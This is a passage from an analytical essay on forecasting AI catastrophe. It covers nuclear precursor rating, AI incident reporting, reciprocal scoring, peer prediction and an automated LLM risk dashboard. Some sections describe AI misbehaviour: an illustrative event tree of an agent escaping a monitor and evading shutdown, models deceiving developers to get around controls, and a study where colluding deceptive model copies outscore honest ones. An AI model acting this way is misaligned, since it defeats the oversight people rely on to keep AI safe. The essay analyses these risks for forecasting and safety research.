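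Precursors have since become rarer. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counted 74 from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so the ratings of precursors are a much better measure of safety than their number.

### Can a model check itself?

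The index depends on the same kind of model it is supposed to test. Suppose a plant's two generators are ten times as likely to fail together as its model assumes. The predicted rate of core damage and the rating of every power cut will then both be too low, so the two will agree despite the error.

The main reply is that observers can check many parts of the model separately. Plants test their backup generators about once a month, and power cuts happen often enough to count, so both have a track record even though core damage does not. The model therefore replaces a question that almost never resolves with many that do. These checks leave untested how the parts behave together in an emergency, including what frightened and tired operators do.

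The NRC also learns from events that don't fit its models. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2004) reported that about 20% of the precursors from 1994 to 2002 began or developed in ways that the plant's own risk study had not explicitly modelled. At one plant, ice blocked the screens on the water intake. At another, concrete sealant that workers had injected into a water tunnel fouled the cooling system. Analysts can add such failures to the models only after they have been discovered.

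Precursors are not independent either. When a blackout hit the north-eastern United States in August 2003, nine plants lost outside power, and the NRC provisionally counted eight precursors. Precursors from power losses tripled between 1993 and 2004 if these eight are included, but there was no significant trend without them. Failures within a single event can also share a cause. The debris that clogged one strainer at Duane Arnold also threatened the other, so the analysts assumed that about 13% of such blockages would affect both.

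With so few serious events, even a statistically significant trend can be misleading. NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* found that precursors rated at least 1 in 10,000 became more frequent between 2003 and 2012, while Hunter found that they became less frequent between 2011 and 2020. Both results depend on the same five events in 2011 and 2012, which came at the end of one period and the start of the other.

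The models also left out some hazards that can cause the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan began with an earthquake and a tsunami. The NRC did not finish adding earthquakes to all its plant models until December 2017, and in 2024 most of the models still left out fires and floods inside the plant. Before the 2017 additions were complete, analysts rated earthquakes that actually shut down a reactor, but they did not routinely ask what an earthquake would have done to a plant with a broken pump.

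Three Mile Island had a precursor. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and 18 months later a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island. The NRC later rated the Davis-Besse event at 1 in 1,000. If the programme had existed then, it would have recorded the event, but with one of the lowest ratings on the list of significant precursors. A good record of near misses can therefore include the precursor to the next disaster without making it stand out.

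### What the method would need in AI

To copy the programme, AI forecasters would need a definition of a near miss, a measure of exposure, compulsory reports and a model that links incidents to catastrophe.

California and New York have written definitions of AI incidents into law, but these focus on harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds it lists require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers near misses in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. But the law sets no numerical threshold for "materially increased", and deciding whether an incident qualifies requires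 some view of how it could lead to catastrophe.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies also disclose some incidents themselves. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

Public databases cover more incidents but select them differently. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news stories, and the OECD runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. Journalists are more likely to hear about a chatbot that insulted a customer than about an agent that tried and failed to disable its monitoring inside a laboratory. The second event could matter far more for catastrophic risk, even though it hurt nobody.

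A rising number of reports is also hard to interpret, because

Reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share reported

Suppose reports of AI incidents rise from 50 to 400 in a year. If use has quadrupled and the share of incidents that people report has doubled from 5% to 10%, those two changes account for the whole eightfold rise, and AI has become no more accident-prone. If the share reported had stayed the same, the rate of incidents would have doubled. A forecaster who looked only at the count would conclude in both cases that AI had become eight times as accident-prone.

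The NRC measures exposure in reactor-years, but AI has no obvious equivalent. A billion short conversations probably create less risk of a model escaping control than a few thousand hours in which agents can change a company's training software. The right measure depends on the kind of catastrophe, so forecasters would need several. They would also have to start again often, because companies replace AI models within months, while a reactor and the risk model built for it can last for decades.

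Compulsory reporting would help but would not remove every bias. American nuclear plants usually don't have to report the failure of a single piece of equipment if the system has a spare, so analysts can miss two faults that overlapped. The NRC publishes every precursor in a searchable database, described on its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page. California keeps individual AI reports confidential but will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Forecasters could predict the numbers in these summaries and be scored within a year, but they would be forecasting companies' reporting habits as well as AI's behaviour.

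### The missing event tree

There is no agreed event tree for estimating the conditional probability of catastrophe given an AI incident. *A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe for risk and decision analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents a related diagram, a fault tree of the combinations of events that could lead to a superintelligence catastrophe, but it does not rate particular incidents.

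The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came closer in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which multiplies the probabilities of six steps to estimate a risk of about 5% by 2070. In the fourth step, AI systems seek power in unintended ways that cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that this power-seeking would then grow until humanity permanently lost power, and a 95% chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. An incident of that size would therefore have a 38% conditional probability of existential catastrophe. But the six steps can't be used to rate the much smaller incidents that companies report today.

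A tree for small incidents might look like this. Suppose an AI agent tries to copy itself to an outside computer and a monitor stops it. Following the NRC's method, analysts would ignore the monitor's success this time and use its usual failure rate. With purely illustrative numbers:

1. The monitor misses 10% of such attempts.
2. A copy that gets out has a 5% chance of finding enough computing power to keep running.
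3. People then have a 2% chance of failing to shut it down before it causes a catastrophe.

The result is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000, which would be well above the NRC's threshold for a precursor. Developers can measure the first number by staging hundreds of attempts, and could perhaps estimate the second in a controlled test. Nobody has a track record of estimating the third, and the result depends heavily on it.

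Multiplying the usual failure rates would also be riskier than it is for a reactor. Unlike a pump, an AI may get past a monitor because it is unusually capable, and the same ability would help it with the later steps. If escaping the monitor raised the other two probabilities to 30% and 20%, the total would be 0.6%, which is 60 times the estimate from the usual rates. The NRC can use past blockages to estimate how often two strainers clog together, but AI developers have no comparable record of several safeguards failing against the same model.

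Forecasters could estimate the missing numbers by judgement, much as they did for the warning events in FRI's conditional trees. They could rate each reported incident and add up the ratings for the year, as the NRC does. The total would depend on all their assumptions, but it could still reveal a gap in their reasoning. If they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% a year but their ratings added up to an average of 0.001% a year, they would have to explain why they expect 99% of the risk to come without a reported near miss, or change one of the numbers.

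## Scoring forecasters against each other when no outcome will come

A forecast that puts the chance of failing to shut down an escaped AI at 2% will probably never be scored against an outcome. An organiser could still score it within days by comparing it with the answers of other skilled forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to do this that should also give forecasters a reason to be honest.

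### How reciprocal scoring works

The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two groups that can't talk to each other. Everyone answers the same questions, and each person's prize falls in proportion to the squared distance between their answer and the other group's median. If that median is 3%, an answer of 4% is one percentage point away and an answer of 8% is five points away, so the second answer reduces the prize by 25 times as much.

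A correct answer earns nothing in itself. The idea is that two groups who can't coordinate will find it easiest to agree on the truth. A forecaster who must guess what capable people will conclude after studying a question has little choice but to study it too. Alexander, in *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021), calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

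Ordinary scores reward forecasters for always answering 0% on extinction. Quick payment also removes this incentive, because the organiser pays long before anyone knows the outcome and answering 0% helps only if the other group does too.

In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of the three numbers is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if one person always does the modelling and the others know it, they can win only by doing it too, so 500 million becomes the only equilibrium. This assumes that everyone who works hard arrives at the same number, which people who study AI risk plainly do not.

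A more general model in the same paper lets forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. Suppose a forecaster's own best estimate is b, they expect the others to average m, and they give the truth a weight of α and the prize a weight of π. Their best answer is

Answer = (αb + πm)/(α + π)

If a forecaster's own belief, b, equals the answer they expect from others, m, their best answer is the honest one. The model makes b and m equal by assuming that each person sees one unbiased piece of evidence, and so has no reason to expect the others' answers to be higher or lower than their own. But participants in the XPT had debated for months and knew that others disagreed. Someone who believes 5%, expects the others to say 1%, and gives the prize three times the weight of the truth should answer (5 + 3 × 1)/4, or 2%.

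### Two tests of the method

The first study used questions with known outcomes so the researchers could check whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate. In June 2021, 1,284 people from an online recruitment site forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and new COVID cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. They told the first group that the five people with the best Brier scores would win $100 each. They told the second that the prizes would go to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions. They told the third that a lottery would decide the winners.

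| Group | People | Error of central forecast | Error across whole range | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lot | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

(All figures are medians. Errors are in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better.)

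On central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did about as well as the Brier score (p = .40) and better than the lottery (p = .001). With the high and low ends of each person's range included, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than the Brier score (p = .03).

However, the study did not test two groups trying to guess each other. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the participants were predicting a separate elite panel and may have assumed that its answers would be close to the truth, in which case they had the same task as the Brier group. The forecasts fit this explanation. For new COVID cases in India, the reciprocal group's median was about 122,000, the lottery group's 117,000 and the superforecasters' 75,000. On several other questions, the reciprocal group also came little or no closer to the panel than the lottery group did. Participants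 seem to have been more careful because they expected a score, without learning what superforecasters think.

Lehmann also cites an experiment on low-probability events in which Atanasov and colleagues scored people against other people's combined answers. Scoring them this way improved accuracy about as much as using the Brier score did, which is encouraging for questions about catastrophe.

The second study used questions that nobody can resolve. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks estimating American COVID deaths. They also estimated how many people would die if the government immediately introduced each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. Asking about immediate action avoids the confounding that affects ordinary conditional forecasts.

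The teams had no contact with each other but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to help most, preventing over 40,000 deaths in 2020, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to help least.

This agreement shows that the method gives stable answers, but the answers could still be wrong, so Karger and colleagues compared them with later research. Forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from the bottom, and a study of European regions also found such bans among the least effective measures. They had ranked the stay-at-home order first among the single policies, but several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders were effective. Alexander doubts that even a close match would prove much,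 since the forecasters could have copied the results of the best-known paper on the subject.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who replied said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference at about 15%.

### Other ways to pay for honest answers

The simplest way to score people without an outcome is to reward them when their answers match. Lehmann gives the example of a game in which two strangers label the same photograph. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Rewarding matches therefore loses knowledge that only a few people have. Economists and computer scientists have designed several schemes to avoid this.

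Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published the original peer prediction method in 2005. It pays people for how well their report predicts a colleague's report, whether or not the two match:

Payment = log P(colleague's report | your report)

Suppose two evaluators separately test an AI model for signs of deception. Everyone agrees that 20% of such models are deceptive, and that an evaluator will find a warning sign in 80% of the deceptive ones and 10% of the others. An evaluator who finds a warning sign should then expect their colleague to find one with a probability of 57%. If they find nothing, the figure is 14%. With natural logarithms, and $2 added to keep every payment positive, the organiser pays:

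| Your report | Colleague reports a warning | Colleague reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | $1.43 | $1.16 |
| No warning | $0.01 | $1.85 |

An evaluator whose colleague reports honestly earns more, on average, by also being honest. One who found a warning sign expects $1.32 for reporting it and $0.81 for hiding it. One who found nothing expects $1.60 for the truth and $1.20 for a false alarm. But if both evaluators always report "no warning", each gets $1.85 every time, while honest evaluators average $1.53.

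One known weakness of peer prediction, listed by Koren (2026) in *Theorist Toolbox*, is that forecasters can score at least as well by coordinating on uninformative reports as by reporting honestly. The method also requires that forecasters share a prior (the same starting probabilities) and that their observations be related. In the original version, the organiser must know the prior too. For AI catastrophe, the organiser would then need to know much of what the forecasters are there to estimate.

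Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, lets the organiser do without the prior. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score has two parts:

Score = log(actual share giving your answer/average predicted share) + sum over all answers of actual share × log(your predicted share/actual share)

The average is a geometric mean. The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions. (Prelec allows the second part any positive weight, here 1.)

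Suppose the question is whether the risk of AI extinction is above 1%, and 40% of forecasters say yes. Those who say yes predict that 35% of forecasters will say yes, and those who say no predict 20%. The geometric averages of the predicted shares are then 25% for yes and 74% for no. A yes answer scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, because it was more common than predicted, and a no answer scores log(0.60/0.74), or −0.20, because it was less common. After adding the score for predicting others' answers, the minority who said yes get 0.46 and the majority who said no get −0.31.

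Forecasters can expect to score better by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the risk is above 1% will usually expect that view to be more common than the rest of the group expects, and so expects a higher score for stating it. The proof requires many respondents who share a prior and want the highest expected score. It also requires that people draw the same conclusions about the group if and only if they hold the same opinion. Unlike scoring by simple agreement, the scheme can favour a minority, but the minority need not be right. A mistaken belief that is spreading faster than people realise also gets a high score.

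A more recent design adds a market in which people see earlier forecasts. In the scheme proposed by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, forecasters arrive one at a time, look at all the previous forecasts and give their own. After each forecast the organiser ends the market with some fixed probability, for instance by rolling a die. The last few people get a flat fee. Everyone else gets a payment that depends on how far they moved the forecast towards the final one:

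Payment = r log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Here q₀ is the previous forecast, q is yours and r is the final one. If you raise the forecast from 10% to 20% and the final forecast is 30%, you gain 0.125. If the final forecast is 10%, you lose 0.037. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so forecasters no longer gain by all copying the same answer.

The final forecaster's estimate is used in place of the outcome because that person has seen the most evidence. If only a few people forecast between you and the last person, you could improve your score by exaggerating, since the last person would partly believe you and end up closer to your number. If the last person couldn't see your forecast, you would score better by moving it toward what everybody believed at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that both incentives weaken as more people add evidence of their own.

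Suppose each person has a private clue that points the right way 70% of the time. The paper's formula then gives an upper limit on the gap between what you believe and what you expect the final forecaster to believe. The gap is at most 8 percentage points if the final forecast draws on 20 clues you haven't seen, and at most 0.6 points if it draws on 50.

The proof assumes that everyone is rational, wants the highest expected payment and starts from the same prior, and that different clues lead to different conclusions. Each clue must also carry some minimum amount of information but not settle the question alone. For AI risk, the hardest condition to meet is that the clues are independent once the true answer is fixed. If fifty people have read the same three reports, they have closer to three independent clues than to fifty. FRI's adversarial collaboration suggests that people don't start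 from the same prior either.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes of this general kind and concluded that nobody should rely on them yet in science, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. Most are so complicated that respondents can't tell how their answers affect their pay, so the incentives have little effect. Reciprocal scoring has an advantage here because anyone can understand being asked to predict what the other group will say.

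### When everyone is wrong together

Anyone who enters a new AI forecasting tournament can look up the XPT's published medians. Copying the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 would take a minute and might well score better than a month of original work.

Karger and colleagues suggest several defences against laziness and cheating. Organisers can require regular contributions to group discussion and give prizes for the best written explanations. They can also keep team members anonymous, so that friends on different teams can't agree on a number, and score people against more than one other team.

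These measures don't help if both groups sincerely share a mistake, as happened in the second study. The teams' combined median forecast for American COVID deaths was 280,000 for 2020, when just under 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when almost 317,000 had died by the end of September. If each team's 2021 median was near the combined figure, a forecaster who wrote 110,000 collected nearly the full prize, while one who wrote 317,000 would have missed the other team's median by more than 200,000. Reciprocal scoring would have penalised anyone who foresaw how bad the pandemic would become, unless they could expect the other team to see it too.

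Private information creates a similar problem. Someone who reads an important article in a language that few others know should ignore it when predicting the other team's forecast. According to the 2021 paper, large teams will rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the person who finds it won't move the team's median without persuading many teammates, and in the XPT months of argument changed few minds.

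The proponents' main reply is to choose the reference group carefully. Alexander explains that this is essential because, if a tournament contains many poor forecasters, the good ones will predict poor answers and everyone will converge on them. Karger and colleagues therefore want only forecasters with proven accuracy who know that the others have it too. A forecaster who suspects that most people are too optimistic about pandemics has no reason to make their own answer more optimistic if the other group's members have well-calibrated records.

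This deals well with careless or ignorant opponents, but the records come mostly from short-range questions about ordinary events. The XPT's superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning Mathematical Olympiad gold, which it later did. A participant whose prize depended on matching the superforecasters would have done best to answer about 2%, even if they correctly thought gold was more likely than not.

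In their 2022 proposal for existential risk tournaments, Karger and colleagues call scores of this kind a "silver standard", an imperfect substitute for real outcomes that researchers should use warily. They would trust such scores only if using them reduces random noise or systematic bias in the forecasts, or helps predict things that researchers can check. One of their suggestions is "shadowing", in which forecasters make two predictions for every slow question, one about the event and one about the other team's median forecast. Researchers can score the second prediction within days. When questions with two- or five-year horizons resolve, researchers can check whether the forecasters who predicted the other team well also predicted the event well, but it would still be a guess that the result holds for questions about 2100.

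### Did the better judges of opinion see less risk?

For forecasts beyond 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

Readers may naturally take this as support for the lower estimates. Predicting a varied group's answers takes effort, knowledge of the arguments and a sense of which ones persuade people, and these should also help in judging the risk itself. Karger and colleagues also report that reciprocal and ordinary accuracy are highly correlated, at least over short periods.

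The pattern could also arise without any difference in skill, because people tend to start from their own opinion when they guess what others think. Suppose the group's median for some risk is 1%, and everyone guesses the geometric midpoint between that and their own belief. A person who believes 0.5% will guess 0.7%, and one who believes 25% will guess 5%. They know the group equally well, but the second person's error is over ten times as large. Even someone who believes 0.01%, a hundredth of the median, will guess 0.1% and miss by only 0.9 percentage points. If the score uses differences in percentage points, a low estimate therefore can't score nearly as badly as a high one.

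The many superforecasters in the XPT also kept the group's central estimate low from the start. If most of the group had been worried AI researchers, the same test might have favoured people with high estimates.

FRI later checked forecasts against real outcomes and found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. This gives the second explanation some support. If predicting people and predicting events took largely the same skill, some of the pattern should have appeared in that check too, though luck in the scores could have hidden it.

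A better test would score people on how well they predict each side separately. The 2021 paper describes something similar in work on relations with China, where Scoblic and colleagues identified four schools of thought and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. For AI, worried participants and sceptics would each predict the other group's median. Being close to the middle of the whole group would no longer help, and those who did well would at least have shown that they understood the people they disagreed with.

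### Letting a later panel decide

FRI's LEAP survey uses a related method for questions that are too vague for an objective test. One such question describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. FRI will settle the question by asking the panelists in 2030 which scenario best matches what happened. The panelists will have seen the events, so this method is closer to ordinary verification than reciprocal scoring is.

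In its first results, published in November 2025, FRI wrote that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that FRI had instead asked what percentage of the panelists would choose each scenario. After further criticism, FRI reworded the finding to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

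The two statements can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability of p. They expect a share a of the panel to choose that scenario if rapid progress happens and a share c to choose it even if it doesn't. Their best prediction of the vote is then

Expected share = pa + (1 − p)c

A forecast that 23% of the panel will report rapid progress could come from someone who puts the chance of rapid progress at 12%, and who expects 80% of the panel to report it if it happens and 15% to report it if it doesn't. It could also come from someone who puts the chance at 38%, and who expects 60% of the panel to report it if it happens and nobody to report it if it doesn't. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the score used absolute instead of squared errors, the first person should answer 15%, because they think that is the most likely result of the vote.

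Bouchard had also objected that "best matching" means only that a scenario is the closest of three. Someone who expected even less progress than the slow scenario describes might still choose it, and Bouchard already considered that scenario very ambitious.

FRI defended the format by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI advanced, so a question about the vote can be scored while a direct question can't. It also argued that an expert with a fixed opinion can still usefully predict what their colleagues will conclude. Both points are reasonable, but the answers still don't show what the experts themselves believed in 2025. At least one superforecaster on the panel misread the question and gave their own probability, so the published average probably mixes answers to two different questions. Asking for both numbers would have avoided this with little extra effort,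 much as shadowing does.

A series of later judgements could in principle be used to score forecasts about much more distant events. Alexander considers a market on whether the United States will have a larger economy than China in 2100. Few people would tie up money for that long, so a market today could pay out according to the price of a second market five years later. The second would pay out according to the price of a third, and so on until the last one settled on the real outcome. An analyst who thinks the true chance is 52% when the market price is 50% could then profit within five years.

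The chain would not work for human extinction. Traders in the final market could collect only if humanity survived, so those interested only in money would price extinction at 0%. Traders in the market before it would expect that price and do the same, and so would traders in every earlier market, back to the present.

### Peer prediction with language models

Developers who test advanced AI face a similar lack of trusted answers, because a model may soon give answers that no human or weaker model can check. In January 2026, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried a form of peer prediction on language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model acts as judge. The judge estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is

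Score = log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer)

If reading the second answer triples the probability the judge assigns to the first, the second model scores log 3, or about 1.1. The judge only has to predict text, so it can score answers without identifying which is true. A truthful, informative answer should make that prediction easier. A model that solves a hard problem correctly can often help the judge predict other models' mistakes, while a model that misunderstands the problem is little help in predicting a correct solution.

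Qiu and colleagues used about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects and kept the correct answers only to check the results. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the judge had only 135 million parameters. Training on a judge's direct grades worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

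Weak judges were an advantage in peer prediction. Judges that graded answers directly did worse than random guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. The proposed explanation is that a weak judge can't solve the problem alone and has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more than a strong judge's and earns a lower score.

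The reverse also holds. In a separate test, peer prediction scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness when the judge had half a billion parameters, but −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Direct grading by the larger judge had a correlation of 0.24. Someone who replaced a weak judge with a stronger one could therefore make the peer prediction scores misleading without noticing, unless they had some questions with known answers.

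Collusion is a harder problem. The researchers ran groups of four copies of the same model and told some of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, a single deceiver scored below the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a much smaller judge, the honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The paper's proofs cover only a model that deceives alone, and it leaves protection against groups to future research.

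How well the method worked also depended heavily on the subject. Average peer prediction scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method resists deception better in scientific subjects because models' starting assumptions differ less there. Starting assumptions differ strongly in forecasts of AI catastrophe, so the mathematics results are a poor guide to how well peer prediction would work for those forecasts. Language models trained on much the same text could also share a mistaken view of the risk without anyone telling them to deceive, and would then raise one another's scores just as the colluding copies did.

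## An automated risk dashboard: tests of consistency and of revisions

In September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which four leading language models estimate the chances of various AI catastrophes every week. Nobody will be able to score most of these forecasts for decades, but their regularity lets researchers run two tests without waiting for outcomes. They can check whether forecasts from the same day contradict one another, and whether forecasts of the same event change over time as a rational forecaster's would.

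In the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. FRI uses the four highest-scoring models on an Epoch AI index of general ability, with at most one from each model family. The dashboard started with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, and two from Anthropic, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. FRI publishes each model's forecasts and the median of the four.

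The main questions concern events that kill at least 10% of the world's population, by dates from six months ahead to 2100. Others cover human disempowerment by AI and smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. The smaller harms can count through illness or economic damage as well as deaths, so one threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The table compares the models' medians on 10 September 2026 with the answers that LEAP's experts gave to similar questions in May and June:

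| Catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | AI models | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Taken together, the models' forecasts are close to the experts' for 2030 but three times as high for 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the four models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and Opus 5's is lower than the experts'.

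Agreement between models would be weak evidence in any case. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, including published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk's models had no web access, but the AIRO models do, so they can look up the LEAP and XPT estimates before giving their own.

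### How well do the models forecast ordinary events?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) begins its case for taking the dashboard seriously with ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasters on questions that resolve fairly soon. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, divides each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

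However, the human forecasts in the comparison are out of date. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that organises many superforecasters, objects that they all come from one exercise in 2024. FRI uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with today's systems, and agrees that this gets less reliable over time. FRI planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Another objection is that forecasters receive the current market price for the half of the test drawn from prediction markets and forecasting sites. FRI considers these questions the better test of judgment because many are about new, one-off events. But Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters had scored worse than they would have by copying the market price. After a correction for the number of forecasters, none had reliably beaten it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters'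 median came closest. A system can therefore do well on these questions by staying near a good market price, but no such price exists for AI catastrophe by 2050.

Metaculus runs a separate contest, FutureEval, in which AI systems compete with its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

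The best AI systems can probably now forecast everyday events about as well as skilled people do. This is less certain for AIRO, because the best systems are mostly specialised, and Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind them. AI forecasters have also done worse on conditional questions and have underestimated AI progress. In the XPT, accuracy on short-run questions did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust.

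### How past questions give away their answers

Researchers could get much faster feedback from backtests, in which a model forecasts from a past date and they immediately compare its answers with what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against trusting claims based on backtests that AI matches superforecasters, because information about the outcomes often reaches the model.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 gives a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. A model that can detect that it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers through their timing. Questions about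 global catastrophe are the extreme case, because nobody would be running an orderly backtest in 2026 if a catastrophe had killed most of humanity in 2015.

Search engines also leak later information, even when researchers restrict them to old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Some pages also change after their stated date. A model's training data can also extend past its stated cutoff date, because developers may add later material during the final stages of training.

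Even a slight leak can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the true outcome, which reduces the Brier score by a share w(2 − w). Suppose that, without a leak, a model would give 40% to an event that happened, for a score of 0.36. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, the forecast becomes 70% and the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

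The usual safeguard is to check whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, comparing earlier and later events that had all resolved after each model's cutoff. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier events, as if they had seen the answers, because models know more about the world as it was near their cutoff. A fairer method is to measure a model's change in accuracy between the two periods and subtract the change for a second model that can't have seen any of the answers. This assumes that both models lose accuracy over time at the same rate, but it makes backtests at least partly usable.

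### Finding contradictions

Consistency checks avoid the problem of leaks because they don't use outcomes. Three kinds apply directly to forecasts of AI catastrophe:

- **Negation.** The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%.
- **Dates.** A catastrophe by 2030 is also a catastrophe by 2050, so the first probability can never be higher than the second.
- **Conditional sums.** A forecast must equal the average of its conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each condition is: P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C).

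The AIRO medians in the table pass the date check, and the forecasts for AI catastrophes are never higher than those for catastrophes from any cause. If every model's forecast for 2030 is lower than its forecast for 2050, the medians will be in the same order. But the medians can fail to add up in conditional sums even when all four models are consistent, so researchers need to check each model separately.

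We can measure a contradiction by treating the forecasts as prices and working out how much a bettor could win whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, and will trade at those prices. A contract that pays $1 if the event happens then trades for 50 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't trades for 60 cents. A bettor sells the forecaster one of each for $1.10. Exactly one contract will pay out, so the bettor owes $1 and keeps 10 cents.

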